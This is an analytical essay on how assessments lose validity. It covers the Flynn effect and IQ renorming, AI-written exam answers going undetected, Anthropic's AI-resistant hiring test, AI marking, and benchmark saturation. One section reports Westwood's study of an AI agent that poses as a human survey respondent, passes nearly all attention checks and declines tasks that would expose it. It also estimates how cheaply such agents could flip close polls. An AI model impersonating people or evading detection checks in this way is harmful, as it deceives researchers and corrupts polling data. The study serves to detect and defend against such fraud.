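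Study 3 paid half of its 148 participants a flat fee, which removed their financial reason for approving. With the flat fee, approvals fell in both groups and the gap between them narrowed from 24 percentage points to 15, though the interaction between the two factors was not significant. The gradual group also decided faster, averaging 5.6 seconds against 7.4, and was less likely to complete word fragments such as "F R _ _ _" with words like "fraud". Gino and Bazerman took both results as signs of a process outside awareness, but someone who had knowingly settled into approving everything would also decide quickly and think little about fraud.

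Study 4 comes closest to isolating a failure to notice, because its 65 participants lost a dollar whenever they approved a false estimate. The gradual group still approved 19%, compared with 3% in the other group. However, the main significance test treated the 390 decisions behind these percentages as independent, although each person had made six. A few people who approved every time could account for much of the difference.

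Another problem with all four studies is that the sudden group had more practice at recognizing $10 in pennies. By round 11, it had seen ten photographs with nearly correct amounts next to them, while the gradual group had seen about three. To show that the gradual rise itself mattered, the studies would have needed a third group that saw the same inflated estimates in random order. If that group had approved as many $14 estimates as the gradual group had, the cause would have been a lack of accurate examples. For AI testing, this would suggest that anchors are valuable, because an evaluator with a few results known to be sound could spot a bad one however slowly it had developed.

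In their conclusion, Gino and Bazerman conceded that they could not tell whether people had missed the change in behavior or had noticed it but not judged it unethical.

### The failed replication

Bazerman's statement, dated 25 February 2025, appears on Many Co-Authors, a website where researchers record who collected and who holds the data behind joint papers. He wrote that he had taken part in a direct replication of one representative study and that "we did not confirm the results of the original paper". He said he had lost faith in the paper's claims and no longer stood by them. According to the same page, Francesca Gino helped collect the data for all four studies, while Bazerman never had access to the raw data and does not have the data needed to reproduce the results.

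The statement does not include the replication's sample size or approval rates, and the link that should lead to them is missing. A large replication that found no gap would be strong evidence against the effect, while a small one that found a gap of ten points, too uncertain to count as confirmation, would be much weaker evidence. In either case, people have relied on the original paper more than its evidence justifies. Its four studies agree, but they come from the same two researchers and share a design, so they don't replace an independent confirmation.

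### Pictures, small lies and bribes

The boiling-frog claim that people literally fail to see slow change has better support from research on vision, where Gino and Bazerman got the idea. In experiments published in 2000, the psychologist Daniel Simons and colleagues showed that people can miss a large change in a picture if it happens gradually enough, though they would readily see the same change if it happened instantly.

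People's tendency to miss slow changes in a picture doesn't carry over easily to reading test results. A sudden change in a picture draws the eye to the spot where it happens, and a slow one doesn't. The viewer also has no copy of the original picture to check against, whereas an evaluator can look up last year's scores. Noticing that a test has lost its validity depends more on reasoning than on eyesight.

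Other experiments have looked at whether people themselves slide gradually into cheating. PRSB, the police registration board in the Australian state of Victoria, summarizes four by David Welsh and colleagues, who found that people cheated more when the stakes were small and the misdeeds easier to rationalize. Welsh and colleagues argue that people justify small lapses more readily than big ones, so they resist misconduct less when it grows in steps. *When Dishonesty Becomes the Default* (2025) lists gradual change among the few factors that researchers have so far suggested help people set aside their moral standards. This evidence is about tolerating misconduct rather than failing to notice it, since people who make excuses for a lapse are aware of it.

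But small steps don't always make people more willing to do wrong. PsyPost, a psychology news site, describes a bidding game by Nils Köbis and colleagues in which players could bribe a public official. Some could offer a private vacation straight away, which secured an advantage in all the later rounds. Others could start with a banquet, which secured it in a quarter of the rounds, and offer the vacation afterwards. The total cost was the same, but players were much more likely to bribe when they could do it in one step. A second study found the same pattern. One large bribe may be easier because it takes only one uncomfortable decision.

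The laboratory evidence for the boiling-frog claim is therefore weak where it matters for AI evaluation. The vision research is sound but concerns a different task, the results on people's own misconduct conflict, and the one experiment on people who check others' work is no longer supported by one of its authors. Evaluators may still miss gradual change, but their silence about a failing test isn't good evidence that they missed the problem.

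A better experiment would use actual evaluators. One group could read a series of reports in which a benchmark's scores climb slowly to 98, while a second group reads a series in which the scores jump to 98 at the end. A third could read the first group's reports in random order. Each evaluator would then say whether the test could still distinguish between the best models, and would be paid for a correct answer. Separately, they would say whether they would approve the test for another year. If gradual change stops people from noticing the problem, the first group should do worse on the first question. If it only makes them more tolerant, the groups should agree that the test no longer works, but the first group should be more willing to approve it.

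## IQ tests: how updated norms hid decades of rising scores

Nobody has run that experiment on AI evaluators, but something similar happened to psychologists who used IQ tests. For much of the twentieth century, people got better at the tests while the published average stayed at 100.

### Why the average is always 100

An IQ score gives a person's position among people of the same age. Before releasing a test, the publisher gives it to a norming sample, a group chosen to represent the population. It then sets the sample's average to 100 and its standard deviation, a measure of spread, to 15. In simplified form,

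IQ = 100 + 15 × (raw score − sample average) ÷ sample standard deviation.

Suppose people in the sample answer 40 questions correctly on average, with a standard deviation of 7.5 questions. Twenty-five years later, the average is 44. On the old norms, that is a score of 100 + 15 × 4 ÷ 7.5 = 108. The publisher then brings out a new edition, tests a new sample and sets its average to 100. The reported mean no longer shows the 8-point gain, and the next edition would remove any further gain in the same way.

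### The table in every manual

Evidence that IQ scores were rising was in print long before anyone drew the general conclusion. In 1981 James Flynn, a political scientist in New Zealand, looked through the manuals of the Wechsler and Stanford-Binet tests, the leading IQ tests, for data on how they correlated with American military tests. Flynn recalled in *Searching for Justice* (1999) that he found no such data, but that each manual had a table of results from people who had taken both the new edition and an older test. Without exception, they had scored higher on the older test. Children who averaged 100 on the revised Wechsler test for children, normed in 1972, averaged 108 on the original, normed in 1947 and 1948.

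The publishers had printed these tables to show that the two tests correlated highly. A correlation measures whether people who do well on one test also do well on the other, so it can't reveal a shift in the average. Adding eight points to everybody's score on the older test leaves the correlation unchanged.

Flynn sent the evidence to the *Harvard Educational Review*, which found it fragmentary and unconvincing. He then looked for every study in which the same people had taken two or more of these tests, and published the results in 1984. The 73 studies, covering 7,500 people, showed that white Americans had gained 14 points between 1932 and 1978, or about 0.3 points a year. Psychologists now call this rise the Flynn effect. *Wait, Where's the Flynn Effect on the WAIS-5?* (Winter, Trudel and Kaufman, 2024) cites a later meta-analysis that put the American rise at 2.31 points a decade.

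The psychologist Arthur Jensen wanted stronger evidence, so he asked for raw scores from whole generations of military recruits on an unchanged test. Flynn found such records in several countries. Dutch, Belgian and Israeli recruits gained 18 to 20 points between 1952 and 1982 on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a set of wordless pattern puzzles.

Other researchers had seen parts of this before. Pietschnig and Voracek (2015), in *One Century of Global IQ Gains*, credit Schaie and Strother with being the first, in 1968, to interpret changes in IQ scores as differences between cohorts. According to Flynn, several scholars had found gains but attributed them to a particular group, country or kind of test.

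### Six points at the cut-off

If performance rises by 0.3 points a year, a test normed 20 years ago overstates a score by 0.3 × 20 = 6 points. This matters little at a score of 120 but a great deal near 70, the usual cut-off for intellectual disability. The last column below assumes normally distributed scores and equal gains for everyone.

| Years since norming | Points overstated | Score recorded for someone who would get 70 on current norms | Share of people scoring below 70 |
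|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 70 | 2.3% |
| 10 | 3 | 73 | 1.4% |
| 20 | 6 | 76 | 0.8% |
| 30 | 9 | 79 | 0.5% |

After 20 years, almost two-thirds of the people who should fall below the line no longer do, although their rank among their contemporaries hasn't changed. New norms reverse this all at once. *Longitudinal IQ Trends in Children Diagnosed with Emotional Disturbance* (2018) used special-education records from nine school districts. Scores dropped substantially for children tested first on old norms and then on new ones, while children retested on the same norms gained slightly. A school that didn't know the norms had changed could easily have blamed its own teaching for the drop.

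In the United States, a few IQ points can also decide whether a state may execute someone. In *Atkins v. Virginia* (2002), the Supreme Court banned the execution of people with intellectual disability but left the definition to the states. Tennessee and Alabama, for example, require an IQ of 70 or below, poor everyday functioning, and onset before age 18.

Diagnostic guidance supports taking the age of a test's norms into account. The American Association on Intellectual and Developmental Disabilities recommends subtracting 0.3 points from a score for each year since the publisher collected the norms. Guidance reproduced by the UNC School of Government warns of "overly high scores due to out-of-date test norms". Winter and colleagues write that courts have typically applied the correction, but some have refused.

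One refusal came from the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit, in *Black v. Carpenter* (2017). Byron Black, sentenced to death in Tennessee, had scored 73 in 1993 and 76 in 1997. His experts wanted to lower the first score to 69 and the second to 70 or 71. The court ruled against him mainly because he had to show that he was disabled before 18, and his school scores of 83 to 97 would have stayed above 70 even after generous corrections. But two of the three judges also objected to the correction itself. They reasoned that if the cut-off had been set in 1917, deducting a century of gains would put most people alive today below it.

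That argument misapplies the correction, which is only for scores based on old norms. An average person today would score about 130 on norms from 1917, and the correction would reduce that to 100. A score from a newly normed test needs no deduction, and about 2.3% of people would score below 70 on such a test however long the rise continued.

The judges' example raises the harder question of whether the law is meant to protect people far below their contemporaries or people below a fixed level of ability. The correction makes sense only if it is meant to protect the first group. The judges also recognized that frequent renorming wouldn't stop the rise in performance and "would only mask" it.

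In May 2026 the Supreme Court dismissed *Hamm v. Smith*, the case of a man with five IQ scores between 72 and 78, without deciding how courts should weigh several scores together. Its earlier rulings require courts to consider measurement error, which can make a score too high or too low. Old norms only push scores upwards while performance is rising. In a dissent, Justice Samuel Alito discussed problems such as anxiety and lack of sleep, and quoted a psychiatric guide as saying there is "no reason why" an IQ score would overestimate someone's intelligence. Out-of-date norms are one such reason, and Flynn had published the evidence in 1984.

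### Anchors and equating

To detect drift between editions, a publisher needs an anchor, which can be a group of people who take both editions or a set of questions that appears in both.

The publisher of the WAIS-5, the 2024 edition of the Wechsler test for adults, gave 186 people both the new edition and its 2008 predecessor, about four weeks apart on average. Some took the old test first and others the new one, so that practice would not favor either edition. From these results, Winter and colleagues calculated a drift of only 1.2 points a decade. A second comparison, in which 98 sixteen-year-olds took the WAIS-5 and the children's test, gave the same figure.

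The standard deduction may therefore be out of date as well. If the lower rate had held for 20 years, a recorded score of 76 would correspond to 73.6 on current norms, which is above the cut-off, but the usual rule would reduce it to 70. Winter and colleagues caution that the samples were small, that the results don't apply to younger children, and that the pandemic came between the two normings. Still, the rate can change, so it should be measured regularly when a deduction based on it can decide whether someone is executed.

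Exam boards more often rely on shared questions. *Educational Measurement* (2026), a handbook of the field, includes a design in which two groups take different versions of a test along with the same anchor questions. Suppose last year's candidates averaged 60 marks and this year's averaged 66 on a new version, with 20 questions common to both. If each group averaged 12 on the common questions, the groups were probably about equally able and the new version is about six marks easier. If this year's group averaged 14 on them instead, at least part of the rise probably comes from better candidates.

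Equating uses such comparisons to find which scores on two versions are equivalent. Kolen's *Traditional Equating Methodology* describes three methods. Mean equating adds or subtracts a constant, so a 66 on the easier version becomes a 60. Linear equating also adjusts for a difference in the spread of scores. Equipercentile equating matches scores that the same percentage of people would reach. Researchers still disagree about which method is best for each situation, according to *The biggest equating study in the world ever*, which compared 69 techniques using data from 1,000 real exams. The choice matters because, as Dorans, Moses and Eignor (2010) warn in *Principles and Practices of Test Score Equating*, one mistake in the conversion can affect every candidate's score. Any method also depends on the anchor questions staying secret, because candidates will look better than they are if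 the questions leak.

Equating keeps test scores on an old standard, while renorming replaces that standard with a current one. If publishers had equated IQ scores to the 1932 norms, the average for white Americans would have reached about 114 by 1978. Psychologists still need current norms to diagnose children, but comparing generations requires a link to the old ones. Developers who replace a saturated AI benchmark with a harder one also lose the trend, unless they run some models on both.

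Publishers now usually renorm IQ tests every 10 to 15 years, whereas the original Wechsler tests for children and adults each went about 25 years without revision. Winter and colleagues attribute the change mainly to the death-penalty cases that followed *Atkins*, but also to clinicians who learned about the Flynn effect in the 1990s and demanded newer norms.

### Old norms or a different construct?

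New norms solve the problem only if the test still measures the same thing. If schools begin teaching children to look for abstract rules, a pattern puzzle that once took unusual reasoning might need only a familiar technique. Two people from different generations could then get the same raw score with different abilities, and subtracting a fixed number of points would not make their scores comparable.

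Psychologists call a test measurement-invariant if people of equal ability have the same chance of answering each question correctly, whichever group they belong to. *Confirming the Cognition of Rising Scores* (2014) adds to the evidence that tests often don't meet this condition when the groups are different generations.

Flynn doubted that the gains were gains in intelligence. They were largest on Raven's puzzles and small or absent in arithmetic and on tests of school achievement. He imagined a Dutch teacher with an IQ of 110, who in 1952 would have been brighter than 75% of her senior students. If the gains were real, 75% of her students in 1982 would have been brighter than she was, and he didn't believe that Dutch teachers had experienced anything like that. The argument is persuasive against a general 20-point rise in intelligence, but teachers might not have noticed a smaller or narrower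 improvement.

The Raven's results threatened Jensen's theory more than anyone else's. His theory centered on *g*, the general factor inferred from people's tendency to do well or badly across many mental tests. He regarded Raven's as the purest measure of *g* and had expected no gains on it. According to Flynn, Jensen later accepted that the gains were a theoretical problem but still distinguished them from a rise in real-world mental ability.

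Later data fit an uneven change in abilities better than a uniform rise in *g*. *To g or Not to g?* followed 1,187 children tested between 1957 and 1999 and found that gains differed substantially between parts of the test and weren't strictly proportional to how closely each part tracked *g*. *Increasing IQ Test Scores and Decreasing g* reports that scores in Austria rose between 2005 and 2018 while the correlations between abilities weakened. Neither result settles whether people reason better in daily life.

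Scores do not always rise. *Measurement-Invariant Fluid Anti-Flynn Effects in Population—Representative German Student Samples (2012–2022)* separated changes in ability from changes in question difficulty and found that German 15-year-olds had become worse at reasoning about shapes. Where performance is falling, old norms make people's scores too low.

### What hid the rise

IQ tests lost validity for only some uses. An old edition could still rank two children who took it in the same week, and Graham (2001) notes that the Flynn effect reveals little about validity within one period. But the old norms became a poor basis for deciding who fell below 70. The average of 100 was never valid evidence about whether generations differed, because publishers fixed it in advance.

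The loss was gradual and took a long time to detect. When the revised children's test replaced the 1949 original after 25 years, the old norms already overstated scores by about eight points. Flynn's paper came roughly ten years after that. In the meantime, the publishers had the figures in their own manuals and a few researchers had reported gains, but the profession as a whole had not recognized the rise.

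Lancaster University's glossary entry on the Flynn effect attributes the delay in noticing the rise to the scoring, because each score is relative to a contemporary average of 100. This explains why nobody could see the rise by comparing the averages of successive editions. It doesn't explain why so few people saw it while the original children's test was in use, since the norms stayed fixed for those 25 years and scores rose gradually. A likely reason is that psychologists mostly test people referred to them for some problem, and they would have had to test a representative group to see the drift.

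A moved reference point therefore did contribute to the delay, but it moved because publishers recalculated the norms, whereas the shift Pauly described in fisheries depended on people forgetting earlier conditions. Even a psychologist who remembered forty years of results would have seen the same average of 100 as a newcomer.

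## Exams, hiring tests and surveys once people use AI to answer them

IQ scores rose because the people taking the tests slowly changed. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, scores on any unsupervised test could rise without such a change, because test-takers could ask a model for the answers. The score no longer shows what the person knows, even if the questions and marking are as good as ever.

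How much validity a test loses depends on how well the model does on it. If a model's answer would get 65 marks, anyone willing to hand it in can get 65. The test can then distinguish only between people who can beat 65, either alone or by improving the model's work. As models get better, this minimum score rises and fewer people can beat it.

### Exam answers from 33 invented students

In the summer of 2023, Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues measured that minimum at the University of Reading in England (*A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system*, 2024). They set up accounts for 33 invented psychology students and submitted 63 exam scripts written by GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Real students submitted 1,134 scripts in the same five modules. The university prohibited AI, but students took the exams at home, unsupervised, with two and a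 half hours for short answers or eight hours for an essay. The researchers used one standard prompt for each type of exam and left the answers almost unedited, which should have made them easier to spot.

Markers flagged four of the 63 scripts, so 94% went undetected. Any suspicion of misconduct counted as detection, and only two of the four flags mentioned AI. On average, the undetected scripts scored just over half a degree class higher than real students' work (a class spans ten marks). They did worse than real students only in the one final-year module, but that result is based on three scripts.

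Overall, 16% of real submissions scored higher than the typical AI script in the same module. If every student had submitted GPT-4's answers whenever these beat their own, the exam could have distinguished only about the top sixth. Scarfe and colleagues point out that some real students had probably used AI too, so the comparison isn't purely between GPT-4 and unaided students.

These exams lost validity in two sudden steps. In 2020, because of the pandemic, students began taking them at home, where they could share answers or pay someone else to write them. Then GPT-4 came out in March 2023, a few months before that year's exams. Staff noticed the second step almost at once. Virtually all the markers said afterwards that they had known AI threatened the exams, and some had put suspicious answers through online AI detectors. They knew the exam was no longer reliable but couldn't tell which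 scripts were affected.

GPT-4 is now an old model, but later evidence doesn't suggest that markers have become better at spotting AI answers. In *Assessment of Large Language Model Performance* (2025), assessors judged whether medical students or Microsoft's Copilot had written answers to essay questions. They were right in 36 of 68 cases, about the rate expected from guessing, and recognized only nine of the 20 AI answers. The sample is small, but these assessors were looking for AI, whereas the markers at Reading didn't know they were part of an experiment.

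### A hiring test and each new Claude

The AI company Anthropic let applicants use AI on one of its hiring tests because they would use it in the job, so cheating wasn't the problem there. Tristan Hume's *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* (2026) describes the test, a take-home task for engineers who make software run faster. Since early 2024, more than 1,000 candidates have tried to speed up a program on a simulated computer chip. The task was long enough that a model couldn't complete it alone.

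By May 2025, more than half of the candidates would have scored higher by giving the whole task to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released in February. Hume then gave the test to a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4, which found a better solution than almost any candidate had in the four hours allowed. But the test could still identify the very strongest candidates. Hume started version 2 at the point where Opus 4 began to struggle. He also cut the time limit to two hours, mainly because four-hour tests were hard to schedule.

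Version 2 lasted several months, until a pre-release copy of Claude Opus 4.5 reached the passing score in under an hour. After two hours it matched the best human result, which came from a candidate who had relied heavily on Claude 4. Hume had helped the model by telling it what score was possible, but more rigorous runs confirmed that it could beat people in two hours.

Some colleagues wanted to ban AI. Hume rejected this because a ban would be hard to enforce and because he wanted candidates to show what they could add to a model's work. Others suggested passing only candidates who did much better than Claude. But candidates spend about half of the two hours understanding the problem, so Hume expected that their best strategy would be only to watch Claude work.

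He first tried a harder problem from his own job, and Opus 4.5 solved that too once it had longer to think. Engineers had struggled with similar problems for years, so the model's training data probably contained plenty of help. He then wrote puzzles for an imaginary machine with very few instructions, in the style of some programming games. Opus 4.5 failed the first one, and colleagues confirmed that people could still outperform it.

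The puzzles no longer resemble the job. Hume regretted this, writing that "realism may be a luxury we no longer have". A high score is now better evidence that a candidate can do something Opus 4.5 could not, but less direct evidence that they can do the work. Early scores matched the quality of candidates' previous work. The job performance of people hired this way will be a better check. Stronger models may be able to solve the puzzles by now.

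Hume found the problem with both Opus models before applicants could use them, so the detection lag was effectively negative. Only a developer can test models before release, but any employer can run a new model on its own hiring test the day it comes out. Hume used candidates' past scores as a fixed baseline, which showed exactly whom the model had outscored.

Anthropic did not redesign the test after the slower rise of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, even though the model had outperformed the typical candidate. Anthropic wanted the test to find exceptional engineers, and it still worked for that purpose. This is a simpler explanation than creeping normality, which the case slightly resembles.

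### Survey respondents who pass every check

Much social science now depends on websites that pay people small sums to answer surveys. To catch people who click without reading, researchers include attention checks, such as an instruction to choose a particular answer. *How online studies must increase their defences against AI* (2026) points out that these checks can't be expected to stop software that follows complex instructions.

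*The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes a program that answers online surveys while posing as a person. It gives OpenAI's o4-mini model invented details such as age, education and income, keeps a record of its earlier answers, and types at a human pace with occasional mistakes. Westwood ran it 300 times on each of 20 attention checks, and it failed ten of the 6,000 trials, a pass rate of 99.8%. It also declined 97.7% of tasks that would have exposed it as a machine, such as reciting the US Constitution.

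Westwood then took seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 presidential campaign and calculated how many fake respondents would have changed which candidate led. Each poll needed between 10 and 52, or between 55 and 97 to put the false leader ahead by more than the margin of error. These numbers are small mainly because the race was close. In a poll of 1,600 people, a one-point lead is 16 respondents, so adding 17 supporters of the other candidate would reverse it, whether they were programs or dishonest humans. AI makes the fraud cheaper. Dartmouth's *Sean Westwood Wins PNAS Prize for AI Polling Study* (2026) puts the price at five cents per fake response, or $2.60 for 52. An attacker would still need accounts on the survey site and would have to be selected for the poll, and Westwood notes that polls that recruit people by postal address are probably immune.

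Showing that fake respondents could get into surveys doesn't show that they have. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) replied that Westwood's case was overstated and confused separate risks. One of these researchers works for Prolific, a leading survey site, and another used to advise it. In April, Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) reported on a study that had found no such infiltration yet, though the Prolific researcher interviewed for the article wasn't confident of predicting even a couple of months ahead.

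The best measurement so far appeared in October 2026, in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) tried 12 ways of detecting AI on 211 people they met in person and on several AI agents. They kept the five checks that people almost never failed and agents often failed. One detects inhuman typing patterns, and another hides an instruction in transparent text that only software reads. Only 2.4% of the people tested in person failed any of the five. Across seven survey sites, the share of respondents who failed at least one ranged from 6% at Prolific, which was statistically indistinguishable from the in-person rate, to 41% on a service using Amazon's Mechanical Turk.

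The suspect responses changed a result. Zhang and colleagues asked how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys, and the average rating was 2.33 on Mechanical Turk and 0.86 in person. Without the suspect responses, the Mechanical Turk average fell to 1.22, and the difference from the in-person average was no longer statistically significant.

The tests could have missed more sophisticated programs. Zhang and colleagues think this unlikely, because the designer of the one agent that passed knew all the tests, and each run cost $6.23 for a survey that paid $1. This is a good argument about people who fake surveys for money, but it is less reassuring about someone who wants to swing a poll, since 52 responses would cost $324 at that price.

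The tests may also miss people who take a survey themselves but let AI write some of their answers. Westwood cites a 2024 study in which 34.3% of a Prolific sample admitted using AI for open-ended questions. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (2026) describes a later pilot on the same site in which 45% of participants tried to copy or paste on a page with such a question, though this doesn't prove that they used AI. Even if Prolific has few automated respondents, it could still collect many AI-written answers.

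By 2024, written answers were therefore doubtful evidence of what people think, and by October 2025 at the latest, passing an attention check was doubtful evidence that a respondent was human. Nobody can date either change precisely, because a fake respondent who passes looks the same in the data as a careful person. An influx of fake respondents might even raise the pass rate on attention checks, which researchers would probably read as better data. Of the three examples, surveys come closest to losing validity unnoticed, because the records look normal and even researchers with perfect memories could have missed the change.

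### AI as the examiner

Universities have also begun to test AI marking, which can make a grade less valid even if the student wrote every word. For *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash mark 761 psychology assignments from three British universities. They used a fifth of the assignments to choose the best prompts and tested the models on the rest. The table compares a weighted average of the three models' marks with the official ones.

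| University | Type of work | Same degree class | Rank correlation | Average error in marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | Supervised exams | 63% | 0.68 | 5.2 |
| Nottingham | Exams and coursework | 53% | 0.48 | 5.2 |
| Manchester Metropolitan | Coursework | 35% | 0.39 | 8.3 |

Human markers also disagree with each other. In earlier studies of similar work, the correlation between two markers ranged from 0.47 to 0.93. The models' correlations were within that range at Cambridge and at or below the bottom of it elsewhere.

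Agreement was worst for the best and weakest work. Compared with the official marks, the models gave about 12 marks fewer to assignments that had earned a first, the top class, and about 12 more to those officially marked below 50. When two assignments were ten marks apart in the official marking, the models put them only 2.5 to 3 marks apart on average. Some narrowing is inevitable because official marks reflect luck as well as merit. But if two human markers' marks had the same spread and correlated at 0.7, assignments ten marks apart in one's marking would be seven apart on average in the other's, more than twice the gap the models left.

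Using several models didn't solve the problem. All three erred in the same direction on 63% of assignments. Corsi and colleagues would have expected 19% if the errors were independent. Three models can therefore agree on a mark and all be wrong. This also matters for AI developers who use models to grade other models' answers.

A university that tested these graders only on Cambridge's exams would have had little warning that they were less accurate at Manchester Metropolitan. In May 2026, the University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays* reported that the researchers suspected the difference came from the range of grades at each university. In their fuller analysis in October, they attributed only 0.4 marks of the 3.1-mark difference in average error to the mix of grades. The rest arose because the graders marked Manchester Metropolitan work less accurately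 than Cambridge work in the same grade band, and the researchers couldn't identify why.

### Why some acted faster than others

Staff at the University of Reading had seen the problem by the summer of 2023, and supervised exams were an obvious remedy that some other universities had already adopted. The university's *AI generated exam answers undetected in real world test* (2024) reported new advice to staff and students and a review of all courses, but Scarfe said the university would not necessarily return fully to handwritten exams. Scarfe and colleagues say universities kept exams at home partly because supervised exams cost more and need space for growing numbers of students. They add that home exams suit people with health problems or caring duties, and that universities compete on student satisfaction.

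The researchers didn't test how much each reason mattered. Still, a shifted baseline is a poor explanation for the delay, because the change was sudden and constantly in the news, and every marker who had worked there before 2023 could remember exams without ChatGPT.

Anthropic also moved quickly partly because a bad test would have led it to hire the wrong engineers, and one employee could write a replacement. Survey researchers have less reason to hurry, since they benefit from cheap answers and, as Zhang and colleagues warn, better checks may make data more expensive.

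STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, changed its rules before AI's effects had fully reached it. A good paper used to be strong evidence that its authors understood the subject, but STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says that AI has made it much easier to solve important problems without such understanding. The committee had also seen submissions rise by 50% and 66% at two related conferences. For its 2027 meeting, it therefore limited each author to five papers, made submissions public under their authors' names, and required a video of an author explaining the work. Authors and reviewers may both use AI under the new rules, which the committee calls experiments.

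The deadline for papers was 2 November 2026, and STOC lists 1,665 submissions, about twice as many as in each of the previous two years. At 20 to 30 minutes each, the videos would take 555 to 833 hours to watch, or six to eight hours for each of the committee's 99 members. To keep this manageable, STOC's *Author Video Instructions* make watching optional, though reviewers may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor. The videos take much less of the committee's time than live interviews would, but they are weaker evidence, because an author can rehearse an explanation that a model wrote and nobody can interrupt with a question.

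## Sixty language-model benchmarks and how fast they saturate

Exams and online surveys lost validity because people could pass the questions to a model. Benchmarks for the models themselves become less useful more directly, through the progress they measure. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, is the most systematic attempt so far to find out how many of them still distinguish between the best models.

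Its researchers started from 61 reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba published about their models between January 2022 and November 2025. The reports used 190 benchmarks, and a search of highly cited papers added two more. The researchers kept text-based benchmarks with clear scoring and reasonably current results. They dropped benchmarks from the reports if fewer than five reports used them, then added benchmarks of scarce kinds, such as multilingual ones. The final 60 were between one month and nine and a half years old.

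This isn't a random sample, so its results don't carry over to AI benchmarks in general. The sample also leaves out most tests that developers had already abandoned, because few recent reports would mention them and nobody would have kept their results up to date.

### Measuring saturation

Under the study's definition, a benchmark is saturated when the top models' scores are too close to tell apart statistically and are near the highest score the test seems to allow. If only the first condition holds, the benchmark has stagnated. Stagnation can end when a new kind of model scores well above a group that was stuck at, say, 40%, but no model can score far above a group at 99%.

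To compare benchmarks, the researchers calculated an index between 0 and 1:

*S* = exp(−*R*²), where *R* = (*s*₁ − *s*₅) ÷ *SE*

Here *s*₁ and *s*₅ are the scores of the first and fifth models, and *SE* is the standard error of the gap between them, which is roughly how much the gap would vary by chance with a different sample of questions. If the two models tie, *R* is 0 and *S* is 1. As the gap grows relative to *SE*, *S* falls towards 0. The researchers called an index of at least 0.7 high and one of at least 0.9 very high.

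The standard error depends on the number of questions, *m*:

*SE* = √[*s*₁(1 − *s*₁)/*m* + *s*₅(1 − *s*₅)/*m*]

Normally *m* would be the number of questions, *n*. The researchers used √*n* instead because their benchmarks ranged from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, and the largest would otherwise have had such small standard errors that they would almost automatically have looked unsaturated.

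That choice greatly affects the result. Suppose the first model scores 95% on a benchmark of 10,000 questions and the fifth scores 93%. With *m* = √10,000 = 100, the standard error is √(0.0475/100 + 0.0651/100) = 0.034, or 3.4 percentage points. *R* is then 0.60, which makes *S* 0.70, just enough to count as high.

| Questions counted | Standard error | *R* | *S* | Saturation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
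| 10,000 (*n*) | 0.34 points | 5.96 | almost 0 | Very low |
| 100 (√*n*, the default) | 3.4 points | 0.60 | 0.70 | High |
| 1 (size ignored) | 34 points | 0.06 | 0.996 | Very high |

A two-point lead on a 10,000-question test is a lead of 200 questions, which is very unlikely to come from luck in the choice of questions. Scores also vary with the wording of prompts and the software around the model, which is a reason to count fewer than 10,000 questions. But the paper gives no evidence that the square root is the right number to use.

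To test how much their results depended on using √*n*, the researchers replaced it with *n*. Only 11 of the 60 benchmarks (18.3%) stayed in the same bin on the five-bin saturation scale. The order of the benchmarks changed much less, with a rank correlation of 0.92. The index is therefore reasonable evidence that one benchmark is more saturated than another, but weak evidence about how many are saturated.

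The index also tests only the first half of the definition. The researchers treated the best score so far as the ceiling, so the leading model is always at the ceiling. LiveBench, a regularly updated general benchmark, got an index of 0.99 although its best models scored only about 79%. The mathematics benchmark MATH-500, whose top five models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%, got 0.92. For the same gap between models, the formula gives a higher index when scores are closer to 50%, where chance variation is greatest. In the example above, scores of 52% and 50% would have given an index of 0.92, compared with 0.70 for 95% and 93%.

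### What the sixty benchmarks show

On the default setting, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had a high index, and 14 of those had a very high one. A high index means that the leading models had similar scores, but some of the 29 benchmarks still had plenty of room for better scores.

The share of benchmarks with a high index was 42.9% among those less than two years old and 54.5% among those more than five years old, but the age trend was not statistically significant. We would expect a bigger difference if benchmarks wore out slowly and steadily. Abandoned tests were missing from the sample, though, which may have hidden such a difference, and like the surveys of fishers, a single snapshot doesn't show how any one test changes as it ages. The clearer finding is that the top models' scores were already close together on more than two-fifths of the youngest tests.

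The study also found no sign that keeping questions private delays saturation. The conference slides for *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* list the protective effect of private tests as a myth. But only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. Even if none of those four had been saturated, compared with 29 of the 56 public ones, a standard exact test would put the probability of this happening by chance at about 6%. The study therefore had little chance of detecting a benefit, and it doesn't show that there is none.

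Larger tests had lower indices, partly because the formula gives them smaller standard errors. Expert-written benchmarks seemed to last longer than crowdsourced ones, but the crowdsourced ones were also older.

Forty of the benchmarks had documented faults, such as wrong answers or questions that had leaked into training data. These were more saturated than the rest but also much older, averaging 51.5 months against 30.9. The age difference made it unclear whether models had exploited the faults or people had had longer to find them.

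### From near zero to the ceiling

The study listed ARC-AGI, a series of abstract puzzles, among the benchmarks that had not saturated despite long exposure. OpenAI's September 2026 model announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists five models that scored between 97.5% and 98.5% on the first version of the puzzles and between 89.2% and 95% on the second.

Scores on FrontierMath Tier 4 have risen quickly. Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, a mostly private set of mathematics problems from the research organization Epoch AI. The best score at Tier 4's launch in July 2025 was about 5%, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位). Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reported 13% for GPT-5 Pro, and its *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reported 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro.

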